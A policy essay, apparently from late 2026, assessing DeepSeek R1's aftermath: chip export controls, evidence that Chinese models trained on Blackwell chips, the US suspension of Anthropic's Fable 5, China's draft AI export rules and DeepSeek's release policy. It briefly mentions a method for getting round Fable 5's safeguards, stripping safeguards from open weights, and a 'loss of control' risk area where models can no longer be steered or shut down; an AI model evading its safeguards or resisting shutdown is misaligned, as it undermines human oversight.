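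Even with permission to sell AI chips in China, Nvidia sold relatively few and had stopped shipping them there by November 2026. For most of the period, then, Chinese developers relied on a mixture of old stock, modest legal purchases, rented or smuggled chips, and whatever Huawei could supply. The supporters' forecast assumed that the United States would keep and enforce strict controls, so the period was not a clean test of that forecast.

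### The hardware behind V4 and Kimi K3

Hours after the V4 preview, Huawei said developers had used its chips for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version. According to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia chips, but Tom's Hardware reported that V4 avoided Nvidia's supply chain entirely.

That is probably wrong. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published in November 2026, gives the technical evidence behind that month's reports of Blackwell traces. Developers fill a new model with starting values before training, and faint traces of those values survive in the finished weights. The researchers recovered these traces and searched for the hardware and settings that would reproduce them. Six models that DeepSeek,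 Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group released since April 2026 matched Blackwell, while the companies' earlier models matched the older Hopper generation. The researchers confirmed the match on physical Blackwell chips for V4-Flash and Kimi K3.

The traces show which chips created the starting values, so the same chips probably did the training. Huawei's statement could also be true, since a developer can start a model on one kind of chip and run a later stage on another.

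Chinese chips are much further along in serving models than in training them. Feng (2026) reported in June, in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, that engineers had used Huawei's chips to refine a DeepSeek model, but that Chinese chipmakers were struggling with the far more complex work of training. Liang evidently expects this to change. According to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*, he told investors that training on more domestic chips was a major priority and that Huawei might start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026.

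If the Blackwell evidence is right, V4 and K3 show that Chinese companies can get around the controls by obtaining barred chips or renting them elsewhere. They do not show that these companies can keep pace using only Chinese chips or chips bought before the rules. Critics can fairly count this as a failure of the policy, though supporters can reply that developers would not go to such trouble for chips they could do without.

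### Signs that serving compute is short

Chinese developers still have trouble serving their models. Moonshot's pause on new Kimi subscriptions in July 2026 is the clearest case, because Taboga attributes it directly to a lack of capacity. DeepSeek expected similar limits on how much work V4 could handle until Huawei shipped its Ascend 950PR systems in large numbers in the second half of 2026, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek Drops Cheaper V4 AI as Huawei Jumps In*.

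K3 was also slow, producing 33 tokens a second against 73 for Fable 5, but that is weaker evidence of a chip shortage. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about four times as many as R1, and large models tend to run slowly. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 produced 177 tokens a second, faster than any American model in Taboga's comparison.

Export controls also can't explain every shortage. *The Epoch Brief* reports that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply worldwide, so American companies run short too. And once a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, hosts with better chips can serve it instead. CAISI ran V4 on rented H200s and Blackwells. Fireworks, an American company that hosts open models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Moonshot and DeepSeek therefore lose customers and income because of the shortage, but it does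 little to limit the use of their models.

### How the forecasts stand

It is too early to judge Amodei's main forecast, that if China could not get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have AI smarter than almost all humans. The period in which he thought such AI was most likely to arrive has another year to run, and the latest date he gave is 2030.

Amodei appears to have been wrong that the period when several companies could make good reasoning models would end rapidly. According to Mozilla, the top four models on the Intelligence Index on 1 September 2026 were closed, but the next four were open. NIST described a growing number of Chinese companies at the front of open-weight development in its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking. Amodei could answer that none of these companies has taken first place, but his essay suggested they would be dropping out of the race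 by now.

He was probably right that the leaders would use far more computing. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train and xAI's Grok 4 about 5 × 10²⁶, though it marks both figures as speculative. Its estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is 5.8 × 10²⁴, about an eleventh of GPT-5's and less than an eightieth of Grok 4's. In January 2025 Amodei estimated that the largest American companies had perhaps two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek. Training compute and chip stocks are different measures, but the much larger gaps in training compute suggest that the American lead has grown.

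The extra computing produced a smaller lead than Amodei's argument implies. K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch AI's index, between Grok 4's 147 and GPT-5's 150, and came out about six months after them. This is the access effect that Heim and Huang described. Having plenty of chips doesn't guarantee a good open model either. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, was 177 days behind the closed leaders on 3 December, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

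CSIS predicted that American models would lead by no more than a year or two. That has held so far, since every estimate in the table is below a year, but the prediction allowed such a wide gap that it was easy to meet.

A steady lag of a few months is consistent with both readings of R1 because critics and supporters of the export controls compare it with different things. Critics had been told that the controls would push China back, but after four years they see Chinese models only months behind American ones. Supporters compare the lag with what Chinese companies might have done with unlimited chips, which nobody can measure.

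Copying could also keep the lag steady almost regardless of export controls. If followers learn from published methods and the leaders' outputs, their delay depends largely on how long they take to work out what the leaders did. A chip shortage might lengthen that delay, but a constant lag doesn't show by how much.

Better evidence would come from a model whose hardware is not in doubt. If a Chinese company trained one entirely on Huawei chips and stayed within a few months of the leaders, including on private tests, supporters of the controls could attribute little of that to smuggling or lax licensing. If, after the United States closed off Blackwell chips, the lag grew to well over a year, critics would have to concede that access to chips had been keeping Chinese developers close. Huawei's promised training chips could make a model trained entirely on its hardware possible in 2027.

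## Who could have stopped the release, and who can now

A Chinese developer with enough chips to match the American leaders still has to decide whether to publish its model. DeepSeek chose to publish R1 in January 2025, and the chip rules gave the US government no say in that decision. DeepSeek could have kept the model weights on its own servers, and the Chinese government could have told it to. Both have since drawn up conditions for publishing later models. The United States has spent much of 2026 debating what to do about the Chinese models already released.

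### The American control on weights

The US rule on model weights was one week old when R1 came out. The Framework for AI Diffusion had added entry 4E091 to the US list of controlled technologies. The Federal Register describes the entry as a control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", meaning models with both civilian and military uses. It applied only to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. V3 had taken about 3.7 × 10²⁴, so R1 would have been far below the threshold even if DeepSeek had kept its weights closed.

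Publishing its weights also put R1 outside the rule. The entry left out any model whose weights the public can freely obtain, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*. American export law had long made a similar exception for software already in wide circulation, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* links that exception to the constitutional protection of free access to information. The exception also has a practical basis, since requiring a licence to export something does little once anyone abroad can download it.

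Because of the exclusion, the American developer of a top closed model could need a licence to send its weights to a single data centre abroad, but it needed none to post them publicly online. Gomes complains that this left most open-source AI development outside the controls. The criticism is fair with respect to American developers, and Washington could have addressed it by rewriting the rule.

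Rewriting the rule would have done little to stop DeepSeek's release. The United States claims authority over some foreign products made with American technology, and DeepSeek had trained R1 on Nvidia chips. But a licence requirement stops a release only if the developer applies and accepts a refusal. A Chinese company that ignored the rule would have risked American penalties only after the weights were public. BIS also dropped the Framework before anyone had to comply with it.

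### The June 2026 directive

With 4E091 gone, the US control list had no entry for model weights in June 2026, so the government used an "is informed" letter to restrict two of Anthropic's models. According to Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, BIS can use such a letter to impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without the usual public consultation, and had earlier blocked chip sales to China this way.

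The letter of 12 June covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter gave no details of the security concern, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards. The government had shared its evidence with the company only verbally. Anthropic, which had an interest in playing the problem down, said that it had seen a demonstration in which the method found a few minor, known software flaws, and that other public models could find them without bypassing any safeguards.

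The Harvard Law Review essay doubts that the order was lawful. American rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, but someone who uses a hosted model never sees the weights, and BIS had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The government could reply that access amounts to a transfer because foreign companies can distil a model from its answers. The essay counters that the rules on releases to foreigners exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, it argues, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chatbot's answers a controlled release.

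The government lifted the order in stages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). In late June it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June, 18 days after the letter, it dropped the remaining restrictions. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote that "a license is no longer required" for either model. In return, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is.

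The government got much of what it wanted despite its shaky legal position because Anthropic ran the models as a service, could switch them off within hours, and needed to stay on reasonable terms with Washington. None of that was true of DeepSeek and R1. The law is clearer about weights than about hosted access. According to the same essay, giving a foreigner a closed model's weights probably counts as releasing technology. American officials therefore have their best legal case over private weights and their most practical control over hosted models, but they have neither over weights that have been published.

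### Bans on the DeepSeek app

Governments in other countries had no warning of R1 and no authority over its developer, but they could restrict the use of DeepSeek's app. Italy banned it, and CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* reports that Taiwan, Australia and South Korea blocked it on government devices soon after the release because of how the company handled data. In the United States, NASA and the Navy told their staff not to use DeepSeek.

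These bans addressed a real problem, since whatever people type into the app goes to DeepSeek's servers. But they did not restrict the weights, so a ministry that banned the app could still run R1 on its own machines.

A government would have found it much harder to keep out the weights themselves. Blocking Hugging Face would have cut off its own researchers from almost every other open model, and people could still have brought in the full R1 on an ordinary external drive.

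Importing governments are in much the same position in late 2026. They can decide which models their own offices, contractors and hospitals may use, and set conditions for cloud companies operating in their territory. These powers let a country protect its public services from a badly secured model, but give it no influence over what people elsewhere do with that model.

### The American dispute over Chinese open models

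The United States also imports open models when the best ones are Chinese, and in 2026 its government considered going well beyond app bans. According to Tech Policy Press, some officials suggested they would soon restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation from American ones. Lawfare reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table".

In July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models. The best-known signatories had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, Microsoft rents those models out, and Meta has published its own.

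The letter's signatories have a good case against restrictions meant as retaliation. DeepSeek earns nothing when an American company runs a downloaded copy of R1 under the MIT licence, so a ban on such use would hurt the American company more than DeepSeek. Sanctions would hurt DeepSeek more than a ban would, because they could scare off paying customers and investors. But sanctions might also persuade Chinese developers that they have little to gain from publishing, which would reduce the supply of open models for everyone else.

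In August the White House produced a framework for testing models' hacking abilities before release. It covers only closed "state-of-the-art" models, and one critic called the omission of open ones "baffling", according to Tech Brew. Tech Brew says open models were probably left out because anyone can download their weights and strip out the safeguards, so a safety review would achieve little, especially a voluntary one.

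The reasoning for exempting open models from review seems backwards. The government can have a closed model withdrawn after release, as it had just shown with Fable 5. With an open model, a test result can change something only in the weeks before publication, and testers can assume that users will remove the safeguards. A better excuse is that Chinese developers were unlikely to volunteer for an American review, but that doesn't explain why American publishers of open weights should be exempt.

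On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models. According to The Record, their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor. The chairs acknowledged that the models are cheap, work well and are easy to customise, but called companies' adoption of them a security risk. They recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative.

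The chairs also warned that removing the models later would take years, whereas Sharma expects a ministry to need months. Years may be realistic for the whole federal government, which buys from thousands of contractors and would first have to find out which of their products contain a Chinese model.

Unlike a general ban, the proposed limits on federal work are fairly easy to enforce, because the government writes the contracts, but they would leave most private use alone. The proposal for American alternatives fits an argument that William Reinsch, a former under secretary of commerce for export administration, makes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*. He argues that overly strict American controls lead buyers to other countries' technology, even when it is worse, and mentions night-vision equipment, commercial satellites and encryption as earlier cases. The column is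 about the June directive, which gave foreign customers a new reason to prefer a model that nobody can switch off.

### China's draft export controls

Only the Chinese government could have stopped R1's release beforehand. DeepSeek is based in China, which already kept a list of technologies whose export was banned or restricted, but large AI models were not on it. DeepSeek had signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025), but these did not prevent it from releasing the model.

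Beijing also had little reason to interfere. According to a later analysis (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), China's leadership has repeatedly treated technology as a source of growth when it thought the country was behind, and tightened control when it felt strong. R1 arrived when China was still trying to catch up, and the model's success did much to restore the leadership's confidence. The pattern implies that tighter rules would follow at some point.

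They came on 16 October 2026, when the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list, among them large models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would have to register before they exported any of them. An account on the social network WeChat with ties to the state broadcaster CCTV then explained how the rules would work. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, gives the main points:

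- Data. Companies could not export large models trained on what China classes as "core data". Models trained on "important data" would face restrictions whatever their size.
- Sensitive uses. The rules would restrict agents above a certain level of performance, and ban the export of agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.
- Computing power. The list would include the design of AI chips and the fast links that join many chips into a cluster.

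The draft also contains three numerical tests for large models: more than 10²⁶ training operations, more than 2 trillion weights, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. It isn't entirely clear what happens when a model meets one of them, but registration seems most likely.

R1 would have been well under the first two limits, but it would almost certainly have met the third test because it shared first place on Chatbot Arena. A ranking test covers efficient models that a limit on computing would leave out. It also makes the rule harder to predict, because a developer can't know its model's rank until it sees what competitors release.

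The draft leaves online access alone. A Chinese company could still offer a restricted model to foreigners through an app, a website or a paid interface. Handing over the technology itself is what would require registration. The American rules on models drew their lines in quite different places:

| Rule | Private weights | Published weights | Hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Framework, January 2025 (rescinded) | Licence for the most advanced closed models | Exempt | Not covered |
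| US letter to Anthropic, June 2026 (withdrawn) | Licence for two models | Not relevant | Licence for all foreign users |
| Chinese draft, October 2026 | Registration for listed models, a ban for some | Apparently the same | Exempt |

China's version bears more directly on the question R1 raised, because it would let a government refuse a release before the developer publishes. It is unclear whether Beijing wants to use that power. The CCTV-linked account wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already "successfully completed the registration process" and could release models openly and license them abroad. It added that AI companies could continue business as usual.

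This account warrants caution because neither DeepSeek nor MiniMax immediately answered Reuters' requests for comment, and the clearance came only six days after a proposal that was open for public comment until 15 November. The companies had reportedly registered, but it is unclear which models this covered. If one registration covers all of DeepSeek's future releases, the draft adds little control. If DeepSeek has to register each new model, Beijing will be able to block releases it dislikes, and its concerns may differ from those of other governments. For example, it might hold back a model with military value to China's rivals but allow one that mostly helps criminals abroad.

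### DeepSeek's release policy

In January 2025, DeepSeek could have stopped R1's release more easily than anyone else, by not uploading it. The company had published no rules about when it would withhold weights. On 3 December 2026, it released a 12-page summary of a policy that includes such rules.

DeepSeek will decide separately whether to approve a model for hosted access and for open-weight release, according to Liu (2026), *DeepSeek Issues AI Risk Management Policy*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The company can therefore approve a model for use on its own website without approving it for download.

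DeepSeek will assess each model in four areas:

- cyberattacks;
- chemical and biological risks;
- harmful manipulation, such as persuading or deceiving people on a large scale;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably steer a model, change it or shut it down.

In each area the company asks what the model is able to do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available protections reduce the risk enough. For open-weight releases it has to answer with the server filters removed. It then assigns a level by comparing the model with others that are already available. ChinaTechNews gives the clearest account of the three levels in English:

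| Level | Ability in a given risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Red-line analysis, protective measures, tests without filters, possibly a phased release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | No release unless the red-line analysis finds a documented safety margin; committee approval |

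A red-line analysis assesses how close the remaining risk is to a level DeepSeek considers unacceptable. If it is too close, the company can postpone the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to Ifeng Technology's *DeepSeek Discloses AI Systemic Risk Management Policy* (2026).

The levels are relative to the models already published. A DeepSeek model slightly worse at hacking than Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which turned Firefox fixes into working attacks, would count as L1 for cyberattacks, so an L1 model can still be dangerous. DeepSeek presumably reasons that a second model of the same strength gives attackers little they don't already have. That is reasonable for a single release, but it lets the least careful publisher set the standard for the others, because the ceiling for L1 rises whenever someone publishes a stronger model.

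DeepSeek seems aware of the problem. Zhidongxi, a Chinese technology news site, reports that the company will record how much risk a release adds by itself and how much it adds together with earlier releases. The policy doesn't specify how large the combined risk may become, though, and it relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits.

L3 may also apply less often than headlines about "red lines" suggested, because the best open models have usually been months behind the best closed ones. DeepSeek would have to catch up with the American leaders in at least one risk area before the strictest condition took effect. Its model could catch up in one area while trailing in the others, which is a good reason to assess the four areas separately.

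The decision rests with an ethics committee of insiders. It has at least seven members from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it invites outside experts when it sees a need. DeepSeek promises to separate the staff who test models from those who manage releases. But it doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of a safety margin, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether an L3 model met the condition. Liu notes that it remains to be seen whether companies will keep such commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek can also change the policy at any time.

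### How R1 would have fared under the policy

DeepSeek has not said where R1 would fall, so any classification is an interpretation. It is natural to compare R1 with the models people could use in January 2025, namely the open models V3 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, and OpenAI's closed model o1. o3 doesn't count because customers could not use it yet.

R1 was clearly better at reasoning and programming than any earlier open-weight model, so it probably reached at least L2 for cyberattacks. One could also argue for L3, since R1 roughly matched o1 on several programming tests. But those tests are only indirect evidence of hacking skill, and settling the question would require comparing the two models' hacking skills directly. For chemical and biological risks, L2 seems more likely, since R1 trailed o1 on doctoral-level science questions. This evidence is also indirect, as most of those questions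 have nothing to do with weapons. DeepSeek's published tests give little idea of R1's level for manipulation or loss of control.

At L2, DeepSeek would have had to test R1 without filters before publishing it, and would have found the high rates of unsafe answers that it later published in *Nature*. Those rates alone would not have justified withholding the model, because they measure how willingly R1 answered, and the policy also requires assessing how much its answers would help someone do serious harm. Even Amodei did not consider the models of that time dangerous when it came to bioweapons.

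The committee would therefore probably have approved R1, but the policy might still have changed how DeepSeek released it. Users could have read the safety results on release day instead of eight months later, and DeepSeek might have trained the model beforehand to refuse more requests. With a phased release, some outside testers could have tried R1 first.

### Copies already made

R1 had been public for more than 22 months when DeepSeek announced these conditions, and nobody could recall it. Özcan and colleagues had warned that this was true of open weights in general. DeepSeek can publish a safer version, but it can't make anyone install it. The MIT licence puts no limits on what people use the model for, and even a stricter licence would only let DeepSeek sue the users it could identify.

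Hugging Face could delete R1 from its site, but new users could still find one of the many copies elsewhere. Amazon plans to retire R1 in March 2027, which will end one hosted service without affecting downloaded files. The US government could order other American hosts to stop offering R1, and the Chinese government could forbid DeepSeek to publish R1's successors. Neither government can find and erase every copy of the weights.

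Governments can still prosecute people who use R1 to commit crimes, and software companies can fix the vulnerabilities it might help someone exploit. Few people have much reason to choose R1 now that they can download far stronger models for free, but attackers can download those models too, so the public is hardly safer.
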